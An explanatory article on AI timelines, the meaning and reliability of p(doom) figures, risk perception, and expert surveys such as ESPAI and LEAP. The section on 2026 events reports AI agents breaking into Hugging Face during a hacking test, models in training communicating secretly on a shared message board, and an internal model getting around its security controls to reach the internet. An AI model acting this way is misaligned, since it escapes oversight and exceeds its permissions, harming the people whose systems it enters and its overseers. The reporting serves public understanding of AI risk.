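# Fear about the pace of AI and whether humanity will survive it: estimates, public opinion and effects on personal and political choices

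## AI timelines, human survival and how people perceive risk

People's fears about artificial intelligence (AI) are mainly that it is improving too fast and that humanity may not survive what it becomes. Researchers and hobbyists argued about both in small circles for decades. Since 2023 the argument has spread to newspapers and the US Senate, and people who take the danger seriously now have to ask whether it should change how they save, what they study, whether they have children and how they vote.

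Much of the disagreement about AI timelines is over what "human-level AI" means. One person who says it is close may mean a very good office assistant, while another may mean a machine that can do every job on Earth.

### What the terms mean

An **AI timeline** is a person's estimate of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. In its fullest form, it assigns probabilities to a range of dates. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. For each question about dates, they asked for three pairs of a year and a probability, fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, and averaged the curves. The result was a 10% chance that unaided machines could outperform humans at every task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. A complaint that AI is moving too fast is not a timeline, because it names neither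 a level of ability nor a date. A year alone is ambiguous, because someone who says "2047" might mean a 50% chance by then or near certainty.

**Artificial general intelligence (AGI)** is AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. A system that could do the desk work of accountants, lawyers, chemists and most other professionals would count, but a program that only plays chess would not, even if it beat every grandmaster. The definition depends heavily on what "most" means, and writers set different thresholds. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) avoided the term in their survey of experts because they did not want respondents to link the questionnaire with particular groups. They coined "high-level machine intelligence" for a machine that could do the work of most professions at least as well as a typical human. One expert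 replied that they could not say what a typical human is.

AI Impacts, the research group behind the 2023 survey, kept the name **high-level machine intelligence (HLMI)** but made the definition stricter. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the group's first survey, requires machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans. Respondents must judge what is feasible, regardless of whether anyone adopts it, so HLMI could exist even if hospitals went on employing human surgeons. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) uses a looser definition, in which machines need only beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks.

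These differences can move an answer by decades. When Grace and colleagues asked about the automation of all *occupations*, the even-odds date was 2116, about 70 years later than when they asked about all *tasks*. An occupation seems to be little more than a bundle of tasks, and the researchers do not know why the two dates differ.

**Superintelligence** is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual tasks, such as physics, military strategy and negotiation. An AI that only matched competent professionals across the board would be AGI but not superintelligence. An AI that was superhuman only at mathematics would be neither.

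An **existential catastrophe** is human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A pandemic that killed a hundred million people would be among the worst events in history, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild.

**Disempowerment** means that humans survive but permanently lose control over their future. For example, people might live long and comfortable lives while AI systems run the economy, the courts and the armies, and nobody could take back control. A government that routinely follows an AI adviser but can still switch it off has not been disempowered.

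People who agree on every fact can still disagree about whether comfortable disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, because the answer depends on what they think humanity's prospects consist of. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) relays a report that some employees of Anthropic, a leading AI company, expect humanity to hand authority to superintelligent systems safely. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has disputed that reporting and rejected the idea that people should surrender their free will to AI. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, argues in *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI's reason is that even a perfectly aligned system, one that has the goals its makers intended,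 could slip beyond human control. A person's "p(doom)", the probability they assign to AI causing an existential catastrophe, may therefore include disempowerment or leave it out.

### How people perceive risk

Psychologists use the term "risk perception" for people's judgments of how likely, frightening and urgent a danger is. The research grew out of the puzzle of why nuclear power often feels less safe than cars, which kill and injure far more people each year.

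In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and three colleagues asked people to rate 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to pesticides, on nine qualities. These were whether people take the risk voluntarily, how soon it kills, how well those exposed understand it, how well science understands it, whether skill or care can avert it, how new it is, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, whether people feel a gut-level dread of it, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal. The ratings fell into two clusters, dread and unfamiliarity. Dread covers dangers that feel catastrophic, deadly and, in later studies, uncontrollable. Unfamiliarity, which the researchers called "unknown risk", covers dangers that are new, delayed in their effects and poorly understood. In *Perception of risk* (1987), Slovic argued that well-intended policies may fail if officials do not understand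 how people think about hazards.

Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the experiment with 83 Americans online. Participants who judged the risk of dying gave the least risky item a 10 and scored the rest in proportion. Nuclear power averaged 64, second only to handguns, while smoking averaged 56 and motor vehicles 50. The same two clusters appeared, and dread counted for more than it had in the 1970s. The sample is small, and the original participants were a very different group, drawn from the Oregon League of Women Voters and their husbands. Yet the two groups, some 35 years apart, ranked the dangers in nearly the same order.

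AI was not on the list, but extinction by AI would score near the extreme of both dimensions on the nine scales: it would be involuntary, uncontrollable, fatal to everyone at once, new, and poorly understood even by specialists. We should therefore expect it to frighten people more than a familiar hazard of the same size. A dreaded danger can also be a large one, so this fear is not evidence that the danger is imaginary. *Bad News Has Wings*, by Jagiello and Hills, suggests that dreaded risks are especially prone to amplification as news of them passes from person to person.

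Judging a danger likely is different from being afraid of it. A nervous flyer can know that the plane is safe and still be frightened, while smokers often know that smoking is dangerous without feeling afraid. Priority is also separate, because it depends on how a danger ranks against other concerns. A voter might think extinction by AI quite possible and lose sleep over it, but still care more about the rent, because it is due on Friday or because she cannot see what a government would do about AI. The 1978 study separated some of these judgments. After rating the risks or the benefits, participants said separately whether each activity's present level of risk was acceptable, and the instructions tied "too risky" to serious action such as legislation. A poll showing that most people worry about AI therefore does not show whether they think extinction is likely or what they would give up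 to prevent it.

Likelihood is especially hard to judge when a danger has no precedent. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of past crashes, but there is no record of civilisations that built superintelligence. Even if humanity survived, we would not know whether a 5% estimate of extinction risk had been wiser than a 50% one. Grace and colleagues write that no established methods exist for making such judgements well, so forecasters combine noisy ones, such as extending past trends, comparing AI with similar events and reasoning about how goal-directed agents behave. Their estimates then depend heavily on which events seem similar. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (L.A. Times, 2026) reports that optimists point to nuclear power and the Y2K computer bug, where people fixed the problems as they emerged. A pessimist could reply that AI, unlike the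 Y2K bug, could plan around the people trying to fix it.

The form of a question can change people's answers, an effect known as question framing. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned respondents to estimate either the year by which high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would reach a given probability or the probability of HLMI by a given year. The date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 17 years away in the first version and 34 years away in the second. This gap suggests that many respondents had no firm date in mind before they were asked.

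### From the 2023 letters to the 2026 pauses

The L.A. Times traces the original debates about superhuman AI to online forums in the 1990s. The worry reached the wider public in 2023, a few months after the launch of ChatGPT. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. In May, the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent researchers in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The statement gives no probability or date, which helps to explain how people with very different estimates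 could all sign it.

In 2026 the worry became tied to specific events. By the summer, companies were using AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, to answer email and make sales calls, and AI systems were solving mathematical problems that had been unsolved for decades. In July about 700 of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, during a test of their hacking skills. Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026), a newsletter essay, that models in training had been able to use a shared message board for months, and that OpenAI discovered this only after the break-in. OpenAI then temporarily paused training a powerful model. Lotz reports that it paused again in September, after an internal model got around its security controls and reached the internet without permission. The same month, a resignation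 from Anthropic drew wide publicity and Amodei called for the industry to slow down.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would put off pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, until January at the earliest. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes him calling six weeks a very substantial delay in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model in research on improving later ones. *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (UNN, 2026) notes that Amodei himself had recommended 60 to 90 days. It also cites a November study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems,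 which found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

Two days later Senator Bernie Sanders called AI a national emergency on the Senate floor. *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (Common Dreams, 2026) reported that Anthropic was halting development of its most advanced models, which is a much bigger step than delaying one stage of training. The race had not stopped, and in early December Mowshowitz's *AI #197* reviewed GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer OpenAI model.

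### When, whether and what to do

People often answer three questions at once: when advanced AI will come, whether humans will survive it, and what anyone should do about it. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%. That estimate combines the first two questions, because it depends on both when advanced AI comes and whether humans survive it. The L.A. Times shortened the period to "this decade" in its summary, which makes the deadline about six years earlier.

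Suppose Alice puts the chance of superintelligence within ten years at 20%, and the chance that it then kills everyone within the same ten years at 50%. If AI could cause extinction in no other way, her total risk estimate is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%. Bob puts the chance of superintelligence in that time at 90%, but the chance of extinction if it arrives at only 11%, so his total is 9.9%. If a new model's abilities then make both of them certain that superintelligence will arrive within the decade, Alice's total rises to 50% and Bob's to 11%. Although their original totals were almost the same, Alice has much more reason than Bob to be frightened by news that AI is advancing faster than expected.

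Deciding what to do also depends on an action's drawbacks and whether it would work. David Krueger, who heads a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, told the L.A. Times that "we need to stop AI now". Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and his company is still building AI. Some industry leaders oppose a slowdown because they want the United States to control the most powerful models. The decision also depends on how much influence a person has. A senator who votes on a ban may change the odds for everybody. A thirty-year-old deciding whether to pay into a pension can't change them, so she has to look for a choice she could live with whether AI comes early, late or without catastrophe.

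## What a probability of doom measures

According to L'Express' *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité*, a Boston programmer first used the term p(doom), short for "probability of doom", in 2009. He was a sceptic who wondered why people had so consistently overestimated the chance of doom, and he suspected that some of them wanted attention. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic writer on AI risk, later popularised the term.

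By the end of 2023, p(doom) had become a topic of small talk. Fast Company's *P(doom) is AI's latest apocalypse metric. Here's how to calculate your score* quotes a New York Times columnist who said strangers had asked for his p(doom) at two tech events that year. The term reached a much wider audience in September 2026, with Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) points out that people make forecasts for many reasons, including conversation, attention and reputation. An estimate meant to guide a decision can't be as vague as one made for those reasons.

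### What an estimate has to specify

A usable estimate fixes four things: the event, the period, the cause, and whether the figure assumes that someone builds AGI.

The most common source of confusion about p(doom) is that people mean different events by "doom". Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, notes that some mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, argues that people should drop the term because they so often misunderstand each other when they use it. A reader's comment under his essay imagines two people, one with a p(doom) of 90% and the other with 5%. Both think AI will very probably take control from humans, and neither is much worried that it will kill everyone. Their numbers differ only because the first person counts loss of control as doom. Their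 real disagreement, which the numbers obscure, is over whether advanced AI is worth the loss of control.

The word "doom" can also make p(doom) sound like the probability that we are already doomed, whatever anyone does, according to a comment on the forum post *taboo p doom*. Most people who use the term mean only the probability that the catastrophe happens.

The period an estimate covers matters just as much. In Shapira's podcast interview *Justin Helps (@Primer on YouTube) is Worried about AI Takeover*, the science educator Justin Helps puts his p(doom) at 5% by 2040 and 70% by 2100. He also says he is about 95% confident that AI would destroy us if it became able to. These three figures are consistent, but any of them could appear in a headline as his p(doom).

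Estimates also differ in which causes they count. Some people count only AI systems that act against their makers' wishes, while others include humans who use AI to build weapons. King notes that many people even include nuclear war and climate change. This choice can change the estimate a lot. The philosopher Toby Ord put the total risk from all causes at about one in six, and AI accounted for only about 10 percentage points of that, according to *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025).

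Finally, a probability of doom depends on whether it is conditional. A conditional probability is the probability of one event given that another happens, such as extinction given that someone builds AGI. A person who doubts that AGI is possible could put the probability of extinction at 50% if someone builds it, but at 1% overall.

Estimates can also depend on unstated assumptions about how people will respond. Someone may give a low number because she expects governments to ban dangerous systems in time. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a reader of Hanania uses this point to argue against treating low forecasts as a reason not to regulate. If the forecasters expect regulation to prevent the disaster, their low estimates don't support leaving AI unregulated.

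*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) defines its estimate clearly enough for readers who disagree to know what they are disputing. The estimate is the probability that AI systems that seek power will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, without assuming that anyone builds such systems. In 2022, Carlsmith put this probability above 10%.

Two people can give the same probability of doom and still disagree if they don't specify the event, time period and conditions they mean. Suppose Priya and Tom both say 10%. Priya means the chance that AI will kill everyone by 2036. Tom means the chance that humans would lose control within the next hundred years if someone built superintelligence in that time. He thinks there is a 40% chance that someone will build it. If only superintelligence could take control, his unconditional estimate is 10% of 40%, or 4%. That estimate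 is for an event people might survive, and it covers a period ten times as long as Priya's.

### How timelines change the number

A comment under *stop talking about p doom*, a copy of King's essay on another forum, suggests splitting p(doom) into the probability of AGI and the probability of doom given AGI. If we ignore catastrophes caused by weaker AI, the two multiply:

P(catastrophe) = P(AGI by 2036) × P(catastrophe soon after | AGI by 2036)

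The vertical bar means "given". Suppose a researcher puts the chance of AGI by 2036 at 50%, and the chance that catastrophe would soon follow at 20%. Her near-term risk is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%. After seeing a series of impressive models, she raises the chance of AGI by 2036 to 80%, and her near-term risk rises to 16%. She thinks AGI is as dangerous as she did before but expects it sooner, though a newspaper might report that she has become much more afraid of AI.

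A forecaster who learns that AI is progressing faster than she expected may hardly change her long-term estimate. If she was already 95% sure that AGI would arrive by 2100, and still gives a 20% chance of catastrophe after it arrives, her estimate of the risk from AGI this century stays at 19%. Faster progress moves much of that risk earlier without increasing the total. This matters much more to someone planning the next ten years than to someone who cares only about whether humanity survives to 2100.

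In practice the two factors may not be independent. Many people who worry about AI think a fast arrival leaves less time to make it safe. If the researcher agrees, she might also raise the second factor, her estimate of the danger, from 20% to 25%, which would make her near-term risk 20%.

### Converting estimates to yearly rates

Estimates cover different periods, so it helps to convert them to a yearly hazard rate, which is the probability that a catastrophe happens in a given year if it has not happened before. An estimate of 10% in ten years leaves a 90% chance of getting through all ten. The yearly chance of survival is then the tenth root of 0.9, or about 0.9895, which makes the average hazard rate about 1.05% a year. For a probability P over n years, the average hazard rate is 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n).

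| Estimate | Average hazard rate per year | Ten-year risk at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% in ten years | 1.05% | 10% |
| 25% over the 74 years to 2100 | 0.39% | 3.8% |
| 10% in a century | 0.11% | 1.0% |

The 25% estimate implies a yearly rate well under half that of 10% in ten years, even though it sounds the most alarming. The yearly rates implied by the two 10% estimates differ by a factor of ten.

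The comparison is only rough, because an average doesn't show how the risk changes over time. Helps's 5% by 2040 works out at about 0.37% a year from 2026. For his total to reach 70% by 2100, the rate after 2040 must average about 1.9% a year, roughly five times as high. A single average for the whole period, about 1.6%, would badly overstate the risk he expects in the next few years.

Projecting a short-term rate forward can overstate the long-term risk. A 10% chance of catastrophe over ten years is equivalent to a steady 1.05% a year, which adds up to 65% over a century. But someone who gives that 10% estimate may think that nearly all the danger lies in the first years of superintelligence and that a civilisation that survives them will be fairly safe, so she might put the risk for the whole century at only 12%. Converting estimates to yearly rates also doesn't make them comparable if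 they differ in the event, cause or condition, as when one is for extinction and another for disempowerment.

### The objection that the numbers mean nothing

Scribner reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who gives a p(doom) himself, said anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make the fullest case against using the numbers, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They start from the premise that a state that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, so a probability should guide policy only if the forecaster can defend it to a sceptic. In their view, a forecaster could do so only by citing past cases, a trusted theory or a record of accurate forecasts, and they argue that none of these works for extinction by AI.

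A base rate is how often something has happened in a group of similar past cases. For car accidents, choosing a somewhat different group of drivers might change the estimate by 20%. Forecasters of AI extinction have used extinct animals, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. They admit that no event has one correct comparison group, but they think the problem is enormously greater for AI extinction than for car accidents.

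A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, yet scientists can estimate the chance that one will. They can work out how often large impacts should occur from the thousands of small ones they have observed, and data from nuclear tests help show how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. These estimates are possible because the physics of asteroids is well tested. Nobody has an equally well-tested theory of how AI companies, governments and superintelligent machines will behave.

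The remaining reason to trust a forecast is the forecaster's record. Someone who has often been right about elections has earned some trust on the next one, but that skill may not carry over to AI extinction. It is also hard to tell from a record whether a forecaster overestimates rare risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G. F always gives the true probability of an event. G does the same but never goes below 1%, so G rates a one-in-a-million danger as one in a hundred. F is the better forecaster, but if the two forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that F scored higher under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

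The setup somewhat overstates the problem. If F and G answered the same questions, luck would affect them alike, and about a hundred thousand questions would be enough under either rule. But no human forecaster answers that many, so someone could exaggerate small risks ten-thousandfold for a whole career without it showing in her scores.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a p(doom) is a guess that looks like a measurement. They reposted the essay in October 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, adding that newer estimates are no more rigorous. They do not accuse forecasters of dishonesty or object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute on its expert panel.

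### What a personal probability can still do

One reply is that a probability need not come from a count of past cases, because a subjective probability measures how confident someone is. *We're all going to die?* (2026), a political scientist's newsletter essay, accepts p(doom) figures as measures of confidence, provided that nobody mistakes them for odds like those of a lottery. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to subjective probabilities in principle either.

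Bets can't define the difference between being 10% and 20% confident of doom, though they are the usual way to define confidence. Someone who is 10% confident of rain, for example, should pay up to £1 for a ticket that pays £10 if it rains. *how to define p doom and why it matters* (2026), a post on LessWrong, explains that a bet on doom is worth nothing, however likely doom is, because it pays out when everyone is dead. Scoring forecasts also fails in practice, because doom can't have happened while anyone is alive to check the scores, so a forecaster who always says 0% will always rank first.

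The post proposes a thought experiment instead. A genie offers someone a wheel that dooms the world with probability p and saves it otherwise. She can spin the wheel or let history take its course. If she is very afraid of AI, she will spin if p is 1% and almost certainly refuse if p is 99%. Her p(doom) is the value of p at which she is indifferent between spinning and not spinning.

This only works if "saved" means the same range of futures that she expects if AI causes no catastrophe. If the genie offered paradise instead, she might accept a higher p just to get it. If that condition is met, the wheel gives 10% a different meaning from 20%, but it can't show whether either is accurate.

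Another reply is that some decisions cannot wait. Engineers warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, even though they had no large statistical trials to rely on. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) uses the case to argue that risk managers routinely work with imprecise, disputed probabilities drawn from expert judgement, because doing nothing is also a choice. This is a good answer to anyone who wants to wait for solid numbers, but the engineers knew a lot about the shuttle, and it is much less clear how much anyone knows about superintelligence.

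Carlsmith gives numbers mainly because "significant risk" is too vague to argue with. But numbers can be unclear too. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist with a p(doom) of 15%, which is about a thousand times what they would call optimistic. Breaking the estimate into steps helps because two people can then find the step on which they disagree.

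Carlsmith warns, though, that dividing an argument into steps can bias the estimate downward, because people may be reluctant to call any premise nearly certain. Someone who gives every step 80% gets a total of 51% if she divides the argument into three steps, but 26% if she divides it into six. Carlsmith's own figure also leaves out catastrophes that do not follow his steps, so he regards it as a lower bound.

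Forecasters can also get some feedback on their predictions. Harford describes the method of Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, as tying a forecast to something measurable, setting a deadline and waiting. Nobody would be left to check an extinction forecast that came true, so Tetlock is now involved in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI forecasters also estimate the risk of smaller disasters, such as the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds. Smaller disasters might reveal something about the larger risks, but only if both have similar causes. A faulty hospital system that kills a thousand patients, for example, may be little help in predicting whether an AI would try to seize power.

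The part of a p(doom) that depends on forecasts of AI progress can already be tested. *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that probabilities make it possible to see who has been right about that progress. Someone who says AGI is 80% likely by 2036 will look worse in 2037 if it hasn't arrived. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that forecasts of progress are useful, but warn that a milestone precise enough to score may not be the one that matters. They cite a Metaculus question on whether machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Forecasters put the chance at 96%, but the question was actually about passing graduate exams. A forecaster can also be excellent on timelines without knowing how likely catastrophe is once AGI exists, and there is still almost no feedback on that second question.

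I think the objection succeeds against anyone who treats 10% as an expert measurement that others should simply accept, but it does not show that the risk is small. In a comment under the original essay, Aryeh Englander asks whether an estimate of 0.01% is just as hard to defend as one of 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that those who want to restrict freedom carry the burden of proof. That is a view about how governments should act under uncertainty, and someone who thinks AI companies are imposing the risk on everybody else could put the burden on the companies.

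### Median and mean

A group's average estimate can also depend heavily on whether it is a mean or a median. If five researchers answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 82%, the median, or middle answer, is 5%, but the mean is 20%, higher than four of the five answers. If the most worried researcher lowered her answer from 82% to 32%, the mean would fall to 10% and the median would stay at 5%. Answers about extinction are often skewed in this way, with many near zero and a few close to 100%.

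The median is therefore the better guide to what a typical respondent thinks. The mean shows how much weight the group as a whole puts on catastrophe. It is the probability you would get, on average, by adopting the estimate of a respondent picked at random. Headline writers can truthfully use either figure but should state which one. A large number of respondents does not make either figure reliable because, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, respondents may share the same biases, and averaging does not remove a shared error.

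The same gap can appear in one person's beliefs. Imagine someone who is 90% sure that AI is fairly safe, with a 1% risk of catastrophe, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is extremely dangerous, with a 91% risk. Her median is 1%, and her mean is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 91%, or 10%. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, argues that means mislead when uncertainty is this wide, and reports that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. That may be true, but the person in this example doesn't know which world she is in, so she needs the mean, which is her overall chance of catastrophe, to decide what to do.

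## What surveys of researchers and forecasters report

Headlines about what AI researchers think of extinction often come from one series of surveys, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). AI Impacts ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 with almost the same questions, so it also shows how opinion has changed. Other surveys report very different figures, mostly because their respondents or questions differ.

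### Four rounds of ESPAI

AI Impacts surveys people who have recently published in leading AI conferences and journals. It sent the first two rounds to researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two large machine-learning conferences, and received 352 and 738 responses. The second round ran from June to August 2022, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). In October 2023 AI Impacts expanded the survey to six venues and offered about 20,000 researchers $50 each to take part. Of these, 2,778 responded, a response rate of 15%.

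The survey has two questions about extinction. One asks for the chance that HLMI's long-run effect on humanity will be extremely good, good, neutral, bad or "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The other asks for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. AI Impacts randomly gives each person either that general version of the second question or one of two narrower ones. One of these counts only catastrophes that happen because humans can't control advanced AI, and the other counts only catastrophes within the next 100 years.

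In 2023, the 1,321 answers to the general version of the question had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reused the question. The median was 10% for the version about control and 5% for the other two questions. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report in the peer-reviewed version of the 2023 paper that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

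Most of these researchers also see a good chance that things go well. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that the median answers in 2016 were 20% for an extremely good outcome, 25% for a good one and 5% for an extremely bad one. The medians for all five outcomes add up to only 80%, since medians of separate answers need not sum to 100%. Even among the 2023 respondents who expected more harm than good, 59% gave an extremely good outcome a chance of 5% or more.

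AI Impacts ran the fourth round in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. AI Impacts calls it the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although its own 2023 round had far more respondents. The detailed figures here come from Portfolio, a Hungarian financial news site. AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers who had published at the six venues in 2023, and 2,052 (10%) replied. After it removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 remained.

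Their median answer to the general question was 10%, twice the 2023 figure, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. The doubling overstates the change, because people tend to answer in round numbers. If 49 out of 100 researchers said 10% and the rest said 5%, the median would be 5%. If two more switched to 10%, the median would double, but the mean would rise only from 7.45% to 7.55%. Something similar probably happened here. Across all three versions of the question in 2024, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, just enough to put the median there, and 26% gave at least 25%.

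The answers date from December 2024, so the break-in at Hugging Face and the other events of 2026 can't explain the rise. The answers also can't show how researchers reacted to those events.

Predicted dates for HLMI have changed much more than estimates of extinction risk. The year by which respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance was 2061 in the first round, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. (The 2023 paper, which Mowshowitz quotes in *AI Impacts Survey*, gives 2060 for the second round.) The expected wait therefore fell from 45 years in the first round to 18 in the fourth. The biggest change came between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, the period in which ChatGPT appeared. Forecasts for narrower abilities also moved earlier. AI Impacts found that the expected wait for AI that can write a bestselling novel fell by more than half, which put the date at about 2030, and that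 researchers expected AI to be able to do their own jobs 25 years sooner than they had in 2022.

### Forecasters and AI-safety leaders

People who publish AI papers have no particular training in forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore includes superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments, in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that LEAP also surveys the same panel repeatedly, which lets researchers follow how individuals change their minds. ESPAI mostly can't do this because each round surveys a new set of authors.

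*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the institute in June 2026, reports forecasts collected in April and May of when most panellists would agree that AGI exists. To qualify, AGI had to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median answer was an 80% chance of such agreement before 2100. Assuming it happens, the median expert gave even odds of it happening by 2050, and the median superforecaster by 2047.

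The 2050 date is not the year by which experts give AGI a 50% chance. For example, someone who puts the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80%, and thinks half of that chance falls before 2050, gives AGI only a 40% chance by 2050, so the year by which she gives it a 50% chance must be later.

In late spring the institute also asked for the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of the world's population, which is more than 800 million people. According to Insider.gr, a Greek site relaying a Bloomberg article on the survey, the panel is the best attempt to forecast such risks that Bloomberg knows of. Bloomberg answered "probably not" to whether AI will kill everyone, but considered the odds still worryingly high. The catastrophe forecast could be scored if it came true, unlike a forecast of extinction. It isn't a p(doom), though, because humanity might recover from such a disaster,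 and the question doesn't cover a future in which AI takes permanent control without killing anyone.

LEAP's results can also be hard to summarise. The institute wrote that the average expert in an earlier round gave a 23% chance to "rapid" progress by 2030 and a 28% chance to slow progress. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in weeks. A reader who checked the full report objected that this summary did not match the experts' answers.

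People who work on AI risk give higher probabilities and earlier dates than ESPAI's respondents. A February 2026 survey covered attendees of that year's Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly, the median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Their median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033. They probably know the arguments about AI risk better than most ESPAI respondents. But many chose this work because they already thought the danger was large, so their estimates don't show what a typical researcher would conclude after studying the subject.

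Self-selection can be even stronger in an audience. People who came to the Harvard event in the study mentioned above answered an adapted version of ESPAI's general question before the discussion. The median answer was in the 40% to 60% range, and the mean was 50.5%. The organisers had added a parenthesis about AI development continuing "unimpeded", which may also have raised the figures.

Some surveys count smaller catastrophes. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that more than 270 experts surveyed for the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* put the chance of catastrophic harm from AI in the next five years at 10% if nobody adds more safeguards. Catastrophic harm meant over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, so a cyberattack that killed nobody could count.

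The most recent poll, and one of the weakest, is an online survey of 103 AI researchers that the news site Cybernews ran from 1 to 9 October 2026. It defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% of respondents (23 people) said that AGI already exists, and another 24.3% expected it within two years. Only 19.4% (20 people) said that current methods are enough to reach AGI, so at least three of those who thought it already exists did not say that current methods are enough.

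### How 3% and 10% can both be right

In a University College London survey, O'Donovan and colleagues asked over 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their concerns, and only 3% named existential risk as the main one, Portfolio reports. People who think the fear of extinction is a fringe view can cite this result. It seems to directly contradict ESPAI, where half the respondents gave extinction or disempowerment a chance of at least 10%.

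The open question measures which risk researchers worry about most, while ESPAI measures how likely they think a risk is. If every researcher thought AI had a 10% chance of causing extinction, but that AI-generated lies were almost certain to damage elections within a few years, they might all name the lies as their main concern. Existential risk would then score 0% in the open question, even though the median probability of extinction would still be 10%.

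ESPAI respondents show the same pattern. When AI Impacts asked them in 2024 about dangers over the next 30 years, 83% said the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% said the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals. A researcher can be more worried about deepfakes and still give an alarming estimate of the chance of extinction when asked.

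The table gathers the main results. A dash means that the response rate is not known.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, 2016 | 352 authors at two conferences | Somewhat above 15% | Chance that HLMI's long-run effect is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | Median 5%; HLMI 2061 |
| ESPAI, June–August 2022 | 738 authors at two conferences | About 17% | Chance that AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5%; HLMI 2059 or 2060 |
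| ESPAI, October 2023 | 2,778 authors at six venues | 15% | Same | Median 5%, mean 16.2%; HLMI 2047 |
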